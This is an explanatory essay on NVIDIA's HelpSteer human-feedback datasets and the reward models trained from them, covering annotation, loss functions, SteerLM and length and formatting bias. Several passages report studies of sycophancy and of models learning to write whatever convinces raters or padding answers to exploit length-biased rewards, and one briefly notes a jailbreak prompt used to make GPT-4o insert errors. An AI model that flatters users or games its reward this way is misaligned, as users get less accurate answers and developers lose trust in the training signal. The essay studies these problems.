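HelpSteer2 had an average of 3.41 annotators per response. If every pair had either three or five annotators, about a fifth had five, and guessing would produce a winner in roughly 40% of evenly matched pairs. This is probably too high for pairs with equal ratings, since NVIDIA added annotators when the ratings were far apart. Still, a good part of the 45.5% could be chance. Some could also come from NVIDIA's instruction to choose the shorter response when two were otherwise tied, which would make annotators agree even if neither response was more helpful.

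Other evidence also suggests that comparisons add something. In early experiments by Wang and colleagues, preference labels derived from differences between ratings trained worse Bradley-Terry models than real comparisons did. They also cite two studies of surveys about personal values. Alwin and Krosnick (1985) found that ratings and rankings gave a similar overall picture but captured different aspects of what people valued. McCarty and Shrum (2000) found that forced rankings separated people's preferences more clearly than ratings did.

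Unlike comparisons, ratings can show whether the preferred response was any good. Response A may beat Response B when both are excellent or when both are poor.

Ratings and preferences became less independent in HelpSteer3-Preference. NVIDIA told annotators to use "slightly better" for a helpfulness difference of 0 or 1, "better" for 1 or 2, and "much better" for 2 or more. An annotator who follows these rules will give preferences that match their ratings, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence that either is right.

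### What annotators write about their choices

Annotators also explained each preference in writing, usually in one or two sentences for HelpSteer3-Preference. Wang and colleagues searched these reasons for words linked to each attribute. For example, they counted "accurate", "wrong" and "missing" as mentions of correctness, and "concise" and "detailed" as mentions of verbosity. By this method, 49.4% of reasons mentioned correctness, 49.5% coherence, 31.2% verbosity, 16.5% helpfulness and 9.2% complexity.

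These counts are weak evidence. NVIDIA has published two analyses of the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference, with the same list of words, and the results are very different:

| Attribute | Keywords, 2024 analysis | Keywords, 2025 analysis | Language model, 2024 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 39.2% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 67.7% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 66.5% | 30.3% |
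| Complexity | 0.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 46.5% | 23.6% |

Neither paper explains why the two keyword counts differ so much. Verbosity also drops from just ahead of coherence in the first count to far behind it in the second. For the last column, Wang and colleagues used an NVIDIA language model to check whether each reason discussed the attribute. Helpfulness ranks first by this method, perhaps because annotators can describe a helpful response without using any of the six words on the helpfulness list.

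Wang and colleagues describe the keyword method as precise but likely to miss things. Even its precision is doubtful, because the keywords are ambiguous. "Information" counts towards correctness, so an annotator who writes that a response gives more information is counted as mentioning correctness, although they may have been thinking about length. "List" and "format" count towards coherence. The method also doesn't record direction, so praise for a concise answer and praise for a detailed one both count as mentions of verbosity.

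Longer reasons are more likely to contain a keyword. Reasons average 483 characters in HelpSteer2-Preference, 215 in HelpSteer3-Preference and 144 in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference. The multilingual part also has the lowest count for every attribute, but its annotators may have cared about the same things and written less.

NVIDIA told HelpSteer3-Preference annotators that length should usually have no direct effect on their choice, except to break ties, yet nearly a third of the reasons they gave contain a verbosity word. Without reading the reasons, we can't tell whether annotators let length influence them more than they should have or used words like "detailed" and "thorough" to mean complete.

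Wang and colleagues also had the language model check the annotators' reasons for factors that had influenced people's judgements in earlier research. Only 5.9% of the HelpSteer2-Preference reasons discussed stylistic qualities such as being friendly, engaging or persuasive, and 1.4% discussed whether a response matched the user's writing style or agreed with the user's beliefs. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that their instructions kept annotators focused on substance. That may be true, but people don't always notice what influences them, and an annotator won over by a confident tone would probably write that the response was accurate.

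### Errors that annotators share

Averaging the ratings of several annotators reduces the effect of one person's careless mistake. But if most annotators make the same mistake, the average will include it, and their high agreement will make the rating look reliable.

A response can get a high correctness rating despite making unsupported claims. The HelpSteer2 instructions required annotators to rate correctness even when they couldn't verify key information, though they were to mark their confidence in the rating as "not confident". In NVIDIA's own example, the third response to the blue-light prompt states that eye damage comes especially from prolonged exposure to artificial sources such as screens. It gets a 4 for correctness, although the source paragraph doesn't mention prolonged exposure or claim that artificial sources are more harmful.

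Hosking and colleagues tested whether confident writing makes factual errors harder to spot. They instructed language models to answer in a more or less assertive style, then compared the errors crowd workers marked with the researchers' own annotations. The crowd workers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in the assertive responses. The study dates from 2023 and used models of that time, and its crowd workers may have had less training than HelpSteer's annotators. But today's models write at least as fluently, so there is little reason to think the problem has gone away.

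Another shared error is a preference for agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied about 15,000 response pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. They had a language model label how the two responses in each pair differed, for example in truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used these labels to predict which response people had preferred. Agreement with the user was one of the strongest predictors, though people also tended to prefer the more truthful response. In a separate test with common misconceptions, people usually preferred a good correction to a persuasive response that agreed with the user, but they did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

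In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which a total of 1,604 people judged advice about their own lives. Participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and trusted the model more, even though these responses made them less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up clicks on GPT-4o the same year fits this pattern.

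HelpSteer's annotators are in a different position, since they mostly judge answers to strangers' questions and have less reason to enjoy the flattery. They can still share a user's misconception, however, and then a response that repeats it will look correct to both. (Training can make such errors more common, because a model may learn to write whatever convinces its raters.)

### Different raters and different users

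An average rating also depends on who gives the ratings. All the annotators for the first two HelpSteer datasets lived in the United States, and Wang and colleagues warn that people elsewhere may have different ideas of what is helpful. HelpSteer3-Preference has a much wider pool of annotators, but it can't show how groups differ. Its STEM annotators mentioned correctness in 62.4% of their reasons, compared with 49.4% for general chat and 41.9% for the multilingual data, but each group judged different prompts, and the multilingual group worked for another contractor and wrote shorter reasons. Researchers can compare groups properly only if the groups judge the same responses, as crowd workers and graduates did for MultiPref.

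Even people who agree on the ratings may want different things. A beginner might want a simple explanation of gravity and a physicist a technical one. In principle, a model trained on separate attributes can serve both. When Wang and colleagues raised the verbosity setting of their HelpSteer model, the average response grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. Complexity was harder to control, and raising it increased the reading level by only about 0.6 of a US school grade.

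*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu et al., 2025) uses HelpSteer2 to test whether a model can choose responses for different users. It represents each user as a profile of desired ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1. Given two responses, a language model predicts the ratings of each, using five similar rated examples as a guide, and the system picks the response whose ratings are closest to the profile. Suppose a user wants 0 for both complexity and verbosity. A response with predicted ratings of 0.25 on each is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or 0.35, from the profile. One with 0.75 for complexity and 0.5 for verbosity is 0.90 away, so the system picks the first.

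On 50 randomly chosen profiles, the method picked the closer response 59.0% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter model and 68.4% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Just describing the profile in the prompt gave 52.0% and 57.2%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the method did only modestly better than that with the smaller model.

Ordinary reward models did about as well as chance when Adams and colleagues averaged over all the profiles. This result is less serious than it seems, because many of the profiles describe preferences that hardly any users have. With five levels for each of five attributes, there are 3,125 possible profiles. Only 25 of them combine the top ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and those differ only in complexity and verbosity. Many of the others favour answers that are unhelpful or wrong, which a reward model should not pick.

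A more realistic test would involve real users, keep correctness high, and vary length and difficulty, the attributes on which sensible users are most likely to differ. Adams and colleagues checked their choices against HelpSteer2's existing ratings from annotators in the United States, and left studies with real users to future work.

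## How are the ratings turned into a reward?

NVIDIA has turned HelpSteer's human judgements into a reward in two main ways. One type of reward model predicts the ratings annotators gave each response, and the other learns from their comparisons which of two responses should score higher. The two types were about equally accurate when NVIDIA tested them on the same prompts and responses, and predicting helpfulness alone worked at least as well as predicting all five attributes. Its newer reward models write an assessment before giving a score. They do better on maths and code but need over a hundred times as much computation.

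### The network

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues built reward models from Llama 3 70B and from an NVIDIA model with 340 billion parameters. These language models represent each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn updates the list using information from earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues feed in a prompt with a complete response and take the final version of the list for the token that marks the end of the response. This list can contain information from the whole prompt and response.

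A single linear layer then turns the list into scores by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. A regression reward model has five sets of weights, one for each HelpSteer attribute, and produces five scores, while a Bradley-Terry model has one set and produces one score. The five scores all come from the same list, so the attributes share nearly the whole network.

### The losses

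A regression model's loss is the squared difference between the predicted rating and the annotators' average. If a response's average helpfulness rating is 3 and the model predicts 2.5, the loss is 0.25. If it predicts 1, the loss is 4. The model has to predict the right rating for each response separately, whether or not there is another response to compare it with.

A Bradley-Terry model only has to get the difference between two rewards right. HelpSteer2-Preference compares three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. Let Δ be the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and let m be the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

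- Regular: −log σ(Δ)
- Margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- Scaled: −m · log σ(Δ)

Suppose annotators found one response much better, so m is 3, and the model gives it a reward 1.0 higher than the other. The regular loss is 0.31, the same as it would be for a slight preference. The margin loss subtracts 3 from the gap, which leaves −2, and comes to 2.13. The scaled loss is three times the regular loss, or 0.94. Wang and colleagues worked out the losses for several such cases:

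| Reward gap | Preference strength | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The regular loss ignores how strongly annotators preferred one response. The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, trains the model to make the gap between the two responses' rewards larger than the preference strength. This assumes that one step on the annotators' scale equals one unit of reward. The scaled loss doesn't need this assumption and has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data.

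Wang and colleagues argue that the margin loss is too high for pairs the model already ranks correctly, which could push the model away from correct predictions. This explanation is doubtful, because training depends on the slope of the loss, not its size. With a reward gap of 1 and a preference strength of 3, the slope is 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss, and both widen the gap.

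The two losses differ more when the model is badly wrong. With a gap of −3, the margin loss's gradient is about as large for a slight preference (0.98) as for a strong one (1.00). The scaled loss's gradient is three times as large for the strong preference (2.86) as for the slight one (0.95). This is probably useful because, as Wang and colleagues also point out, annotators are more likely to make mistakes about slight differences. On RewardBench, the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%, and the others each scored 91.5%.

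### Comparing scores across prompts

A Bradley-Terry model's rewards can include a different constant for each prompt, so a response with a reward of 4 may be worse than a response with a reward of 2 to another prompt. The rewards can also be centred far from zero. On RewardBench, the best model in the 2024 comparison gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was about as likely to be the chosen response as the rejected one.

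Regression scores are comparable across prompts because annotators used the same definitions for all of them. A predicted helpfulness of 4 means that the response does exactly what the user wanted, whether that was a poem or a yes-or-no answer. A developer can therefore keep every response in a large set that scores above 3.5, for example. With a Bradley-Terry model, the developer can only keep the best of several responses to the same prompt. However, regression scores are only as comparable as the ratings, so if annotators are more lenient about poems than about history questions, the predictions will be too.

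Wang and colleagues also claimed that the varying constants make it harder to train a chat model against a Bradley-Terry reward. The constants don't change which policy is ideal, because a constant shared by every response to a prompt cancels out. They also cancel out in REINFORCE. If four responses score 11, 12, 13 and 16 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 6, each baseline also rises by 10, so the updates stay the same. PPO is more exposed to the problem because its extra network has to learn the expected reward for each prompt.

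### Combining the five scores

Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so a model that predicts five ratings needs a rule for combining them. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

A response with predicted ratings of 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness and 4 for coherence gets a reward of 1.95 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 6.15. A response with ratings of 4, 3 and 3 gets a higher reward, 2.6 + 2.4 + 1.35 = 6.35, because a point of helpfulness adds more to the reward (0.65) than a point of coherence (0.45). Complexity and verbosity have zero weight, although a developer could give verbosity a negative weight to discourage long answers.

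Before using this reward in PPO, Wang and colleagues subtracted the average reward of HelpSteer2's responses and divided by the standard deviation. Dividing changes how much a given difference in reward matters relative to the KL penalty. If the standard deviation were 2, for example, the gap of 0.20 between these two responses would shrink to 0.10.

Wang and colleagues found the weights through a search on RewardBench, not by judging what users value. Correctness has a higher weight than helpfulness, but the difference means little. The two ratings are so closely correlated that moving some weight from one to the other would leave most pairs of responses in the same order.

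### Ratings or comparisons?

Before HelpSteer2-Preference, it was hard to tell whether regression or Bradley-Terry models were better, because rating and comparison datasets contained different prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues had both ratings and comparisons for HelpSteer2, so they could train each type of model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on largely the same prompts and responses.

| Reward model | RewardBench score |
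|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1% |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch score only 0.3 percentage points apart. This is effectively a tie, because a score near 93% on 2,985 tasks has a standard error of about half a point from task sampling alone. Small changes to the training data also move the scores. When Wang and colleagues removed 42 prompts (out of about 10,000) that shared wording with RewardBench, the combined model's score fell from 93.7% to 93.3%.

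The other four attributes did not make the reward model more accurate on this test, which is not very surprising given how little their ratings add to helpfulness. The five-attribute model scored 0.6 points below the one that predicted only helpfulness, even though it had the advantage of weights chosen on RewardBench itself. Wang and colleagues searched for these weights using values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each attribute, which allows about 4 million combinations. The five-attribute model was ahead in only one of the four categories, the hard chat tasks, with 85.5% against 84.2%.

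Ratings and comparisons seemed to complement each other. Wang and colleagues first trained a model to predict helpfulness, then continued training it on the comparisons with the scaled loss, which raised its score from 93.0% to 93.7%. To check whether the comparisons themselves were responsible, they repeated the second stage with pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings, and the model scored 92.9%, no better than the starting model. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave only 92.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of Bradley-Terry rewards, which means that the second stage starts with predictions far outside the 0 to 4 rating scale.

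For the last step, extrapolation, they took the change in the network's weights during the second stage and extended it by a factor of 1.52, on the idea that if a change improved the model, taking it somewhat further may improve it again. But they searched through 29 factors, presumably using RewardBench to choose between them, so some of the extra 0.4 points may be luck. They also chose each model's final checkpoint by its RewardBench score.

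The same experiments give some support to NVIDIA's filtering of annotations. The combined model's score fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when Wang and colleagues put back the pairs on which annotators had disagreed widely, and to 92.3% when they also used every annotation instead of the closest three. But RewardBench has a designated winner for every pair, so it can't show how filtering affects a reward model's scores for responses that people would reasonably disagree about.

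### What the other attributes are good for

Separate scores make a reward model easier to interpret. Five predicted ratings might show that a response is accurate but long-winded, while a Bradley-Terry reward of −12 doesn't show what is wrong with it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for selecting fine-tuning data, and Bradley-Terry models for RLHF, where a small gain in accuracy matters more than an explanation.

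Complexity and verbosity are probably the most useful of the extra attributes for selecting data, because they are only weakly related to helpfulness. A developer who wants simple, short answers can filter for them without losing many helpful ones. Filtering for correctness would mostly remove the same responses as filtering for helpfulness.

### SteerLM

NVIDIA originally collected the ratings for SteerLM, an alternative to RLHF that trains a chat model to write responses with requested attribute ratings. In the first HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model to predict the ratings and used it to label the responses in Open Assistant. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B to write each response given its prompt and ratings. The finished model takes a prompt and a set of desired ratings, such as 4 for helpfulness and correctness.

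Ordinary supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate every response in its training data, including the bad ones. SteerLM can use bad responses because the model learns to associate them with low ratings and is later asked for high ones. The original method also has an optional step in which the model writes new responses for further training, but Wang and colleagues skipped it because it helped very little. Without this step, the chat model trains only on existing text, so it can't find responses that exploit mistakes in the predicted ratings, but it also gets no feedback on its own responses.

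SteerLM scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench. A model that Wang and colleagues trained with RLHF on HH-RLHF scored 7.21 and took about five times as much computation to train. Twelve volunteers ranked responses to 80 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred SteerLM to the RLHF model 62.9% of the time and to Meta's Llama 2 Chat 57.5% of the time.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of the method from that of the data, because only SteerLM used HelpSteer. When Wang and colleagues used only the Open Assistant attributes, SteerLM's score fell to 6.90, compared with 6.98 for DPO trained on Open Assistant. So most of SteerLM's lead probably came from HelpSteer's ratings rather than the method.

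Requesting the top rating for every attribute isn't always best. With HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues got better responses by setting complexity and verbosity to 2 instead of 4. Responses in HelpSteer2 are about three times as long as those in the first dataset, so a verbosity of 4 means a much longer answer than it did before.

Another weakness of SteerLM is that nothing in its training checks whether the model's responses actually have the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced with HelpSteer2, addresses this with Bayes' rule. If a is the set of requested ratings, x the prompt and y a response, the ideal model gives each response a probability

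P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

The last term is how likely an ordinary fine-tuned model is to write the response, and the term before it is how likely the response is to have the requested ratings. Suppose the ordinary model writes response A 10% of the time and response B 2% of the time. A has a 20% chance of having the requested ratings, and B has a 90% chance. Multiplying the two terms gives 0.020 for A and 0.018 for B, so B goes from a fifth as likely as A to nearly as likely.

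A regression model predicts a rating, not a probability, so Wang and colleagues turned each prediction into a probability distribution over nearby ratings. For a predicted helpfulness of 3, its standard deviation is about a third of a point. They then sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained the model towards the ideal probabilities, and did this twice.

SteerLM 2.0 has the same kind of goal as RLHF, with a reward for matching the requested ratings. The ideal RLHF policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r / β). If the reward r is the logarithm of P(a | x, y) and β is 1, this is the formula above.

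The evidence that SteerLM 2.0 works is thin. It scored 8.28 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.17 for SteerLM, 8.13 for PPO and 7.96 for the fine-tuned starting model. But it scored lower than the starting model on Arena Hard (39.1 against 39.6) and on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval (29.9 against 32.9). Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoints to keep, so it was the least independent of these tests. For HelpSteer3-Preference, they trained their chat models with REINFORCE instead.

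### Reward models that write before they score

Wang and colleagues also tried to use the reasons that annotators had written for HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained a model to compare two responses in writing, as the annotators had, and then name the better one. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench. A version that only named the winner scored 90.0%, so imitating the explanations made the model less accurate. The reasons may not have been a good guide to how people chose, and the dataset was small.

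For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of imitation to train generative reward models, which write a critique and then give a score. The method follows earlier work by DeepSeek. It didn't work when they started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, but it did with a 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that already reasoned at length before answering.

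These models were tested on two newer benchmarks. RM-Bench pairs good responses with bad ones and varies their length and formatting. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model, followed by that of a generative model trained on the same data.

| Training data | RM-Bench chat | RM-Bench maths | RM-Bench code | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
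|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 73.6 → 73.7 | 82.7 → 91.4 | 66.1 → 75.0 | 78.5 → 82.7 | 68.9 → 75.1 |
| Its English parts | 75.4 → 73.6 | 84.5 → 92.7 | 69.3 → 74.7 | 79.9 → 82.8 | 73.7 → 73.4 |
| Its multilingual part | 86.2 → 77.2 | 82.4 → 91.9 | 66.8 → 74.7 | 82.4 → 84.2 | 69.4 → 72.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.6 → 69.9 | 74.1 → 91.2 | 63.7 → 73.9 | 77.3 → 81.7 | 68.6 → 72.0 |

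Wang and colleagues emphasise the best overall results, which rose from 82.4% to 84.2% on RM-Bench and from 73.7% to 75.1% on JudgeBench. But the improvement on RM-Bench comes from maths and code. On chat, where developers most need a reward model, the generative models did no better than the Bradley-Terry models, and in two cases did much worse.

The starting models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a critique. All four generative models scored between 91% and 93% on maths, whichever data they trained on, while the Bradley-Terry models ranged from 74% to 85%. The reasoning model could probably solve many of these problems before training on any HelpSteer data.

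Generative models also need more computation, because a critique can take hundreds of tokens. Wang and colleagues estimate that one assessment takes more than 100 times as much computation as a Bradley-Terry score. Averaging the scores from 32 assessments raised the best results to 85.5% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench, but multiplied the computation by another 32. In 2025, Wang and colleagues considered generative models much less practical for RLHF and suggested using them for small evaluations.

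### How developers use HelpSteer data now

Other developers have mixed HelpSteer2 with data labelled by language models. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, which produced HelpSteer2, tested two such mixtures from late 2024, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, by training the same Llama model on each. The resulting reward models scored 73.6% and 76.3% on RM-Bench, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on HelpSteer2-Preference, which is smaller but carefully labelled by humans.

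NVIDIA soon began using generative reward models for RLHF despite the extra computation they require. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on a small open model, describes training a 235-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family to judge responses. The training data combined HelpSteer3, synthetic safety examples and human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. The judge reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, rates the helpfulness of each from 1 to 5, and scores the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

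During training, the judge loses one point of reward for each point of difference between these three numbers and their human labels, and 10 points if its output has the wrong format. Suppose the human labels are 4 and 2 for helpfulness and 2 for the ranking. If the judge gives 5, 2 and 1, its reward is −1 − 0 − 1 = −2. Its written reasoning isn't scored directly, so the judge can reason in whatever way leads to accurate scores. NVIDIA still uses both ratings and comparisons, but of the five attributes, the judge predicts only helpfulness.

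To train the chat model, NVIDIA generates 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgements, so NVIDIA arranges the responses in a ring and compares each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16. With 128 prompts in a batch, each update still takes 2,048 written judgements. A response's basic reward is its average helpfulness score from the two comparisons, and NVIDIA then adjusts this reward for length.

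If two responses get the same helpfulness score, NVIDIA uses their ranking to break the tie. It adds 3.5 minus the ranking to the first response's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's. For example, if both get 4 and the ranking is 2, the scores become 5.5 and 2.5. Oddly, two responses that the judge rated equally helpful end up 3 points apart, while responses rated 4 and 3 stay only 1 point apart.

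*Nemotron 3 Nano* justifies the extra computation of a generative reward model by citing studies in which such models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models, which should make them harder for a chat model to exploit. The HelpSteer3-Preference results for chat don't clearly support this, although NVIDIA's new judge is much larger and was trained on more data.

NVIDIA used the same data and the same kind of judge for another model in 2026, but went back to comparing every pair of responses to get a better training signal (*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 2026). *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also cites HelpSteer3-Preference, along with binary flexible feedback, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to bridge the gap between human feedback and verifiable rewards.

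*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), which covers a newer NVIDIA model, bases the reward for tasks that use software tools on the share of required criteria the model meets, with deductions for breaking rules. Such rewards suit tasks for which experts can write down in advance what a good result must contain.

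## Why do reward models favour length and formatting, and by how much?

Reward models favour long, well-formatted responses because annotators choose such responses slightly more often, and because a network can detect length much more easily than correctness. The strength of the effect varies widely. In one test, lengthening the wrong answers cut one HelpSteer3 reward model's accuracy by 25 percentage points and another's by 6. Some newer reward models instead score correct answers lower for being long.

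### How length gets into the reward

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. One response recommends salt and cold water. Another also explains how long to wait and what to do if the stain has dried. Most annotators will probably choose the longer response because it contains more of what the user needs. Over thousands of such pairs, annotators choose the longer response somewhat more often.

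Training strengthens whatever helps the network predict the annotators' choices. The network can detect which response is longer without encoding any facts about stains, which it would need to detect that the advice about dried stains is wrong. Relying on length can therefore lower the loss even on pairs whose content the network can't evaluate.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found signs that reward models favour length in three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD consists of conversations with machine-made labels. They tracked the rewards the model gave both responses in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap between the two rewards stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little about them. When the model was confident,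 it usually favoured the longer response, and nearly all its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter response was labelled as better.

| Dataset | How often the longer response wins | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The correlations come from sets of eight responses to the same prompt. Length can be a poor guide to WebGPT's labels and still follow the reward closely, because the percentage shows how well length predicts people's choices, while the correlation shows how much of the variation in the model's own scores goes with length. A reward model that learned nothing from WebGPT except that longer responses win 55.7% of the time would, by the Bradley-Terry formula, score the longer response only 0.23 higher, but length would explain every difference between its scores.

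Training can turn this small lead into a strong tendency to write longer responses. Singhal and colleagues used a KL coefficient β of 0.04. At that value, if two responses start out equally likely, a lead of 0.23 makes the longer one about 300 times as likely as the shorter one under the ideal policy. If the reward model responds to length itself, the policy can raise its reward just as well by repeating a point as by adding the kind of detail that made longer responses win.

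### Useful detail and padding

A reward model's preference for longer responses is a bias only if length raises the reward by more than the added quality justifies. If a user asks how to remove a wine stain, advice about dried stains improves the response and should raise the reward, but a paragraph on the history of wine should not. Both additions make the response longer, so a correlation between reward and length can't distinguish them.

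The same goes for formatting. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow but would look strange in a letter of condolence. Wang and colleagues suggest that HelpSteer3-Preference annotators liked formatted responses because headings and lists made the text's structure clearer on screen. NVIDIA's instructions also encouraged this preference.

In the Manning edition of his book, Lambert argues that style is part of what people value. His example is the Llama 3 chat models, whose high scores on Chatbot Arena people generally attribute to a more fun personality. He argues that RLHF would still be valuable if it only made models more fun. A reward model can reasonably use style to rank two correct answers, but it shouldn't rank a wrong answer above a correct one because the wrong one is longer.

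### The first estimates

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, then grouped the responses from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges. Responses in the same group are about equally long, so a difference in their rewards must come mostly from something other than length.

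On WebGPT, training raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens and the average reward by 0.82. Among responses of similar length, the reward rose by 0.02, about 2% of the total gain. This share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The WebGPT figure is shaky because the responses from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average length at 120 tokens, the share rose to 15%, but the total gain was much smaller. The figure for Stack may be higher because its responses were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

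In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

For the WebGPT dataset, the target length was 156 tokens. A response of that length gets a reward of 1 and one half as long gets 0.5, regardless of content. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, preferred the resulting policy's responses to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF with a learned reward model. The length formula scored slightly higher than the learned reward on the other two datasets, with 59% against 58% on Stack and 64% against 63% on RLCD.

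This result reflects poorly on the reward models, but it doesn't show that length alone determined the judges' preferences. Singhal and colleagues also tested picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model. On Stack, these responses won 57% of the time, almost as often as those from the trained policies. On WebGPT, they won only 48% of the time, even though they averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the policy trained on the length formula. So training on length must have changed something else about the WebGPT responses too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive writing.

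The judges were language models that may themselves be biased towards longer responses, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have found the responses better. The policies and reward models were also small and date from 2023.

### Length and formatting in human votes

Chatbot Arena provides evidence from people, whose votes it uses to rank chat models. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each chat model a strength. In 2024, the site's operators added terms for the differences between the two responses in length and in Markdown, the plain-text code for headings, lists and bold type. Each term's coefficient measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning votes. The strengths then estimate how the chat models would rank if their responses had the same style.

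LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that correcting for style changed the ranking, and suggests that style partly explains why GPT-4o-mini had ranked so high and Claude so low. According to the version of the analysis that Arena hosts, length was the dominant factor and Markdown had much smaller effects. Other rankings have since adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that adjusts for length, Markdown and how long responses take to load.

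These estimates can't separate bias from good judgement, because voters may choose a longer response for its length or for its completeness, and the length coefficient includes both. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Arena warns that this analysis is only observational, and that a positive tone may go together with better answers.

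In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji generated answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A reward model that favours long, fluent text may therefore be reproducing its annotators' preferences quite accurately.

### RM-Bench: style against correctness

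In older reward model tests, style can reveal which response is correct. Wang and colleagues point out that in RewardBench's maths tasks, the chosen responses put the final answer in a box, whereas the rejected ones put it after a "# Answer" heading. A reward model could pass by recognising the format, without checking the maths.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by having GPT-4o write nearly all the responses, both right and wrong. For the chat questions, GPT-4o wrote an answer, then inserted factual errors into it in response to a jailbreak prompt. People checked that the original was correct and the altered version was not. For maths and code, Liu and colleagues generated many answers to each problem and used known solutions or software tests to find a correct and an incorrect one. The safety questions test whether a reward model prefers refusals of harmful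 requests and proper answers to harmless ones.

GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: a detailed original with Markdown formatting, the same content without the formatting, and a short summary. In the chat section, correct answers in these styles average 423, 351 and 40 tokens, respectively.

Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per question. In the three "easy" comparisons, the correct answer is more detailed or more formatted than the wrong one. In the three "normal" ones, the styles match. In the three "hard" ones, the wrong answer is the more detailed or formatted one. A reward model that always picked the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy comparisons and 0% on hard ones, while one that responded only to correctness would score the same on both. The gap between the easy and hard scores indicates how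 sensitive a reward model is to style.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence correctly stating that Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, illustrates superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". Adding a mention of "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong sentence raised its reward to 4.66, a change 19 times as large as the one caused by the error.

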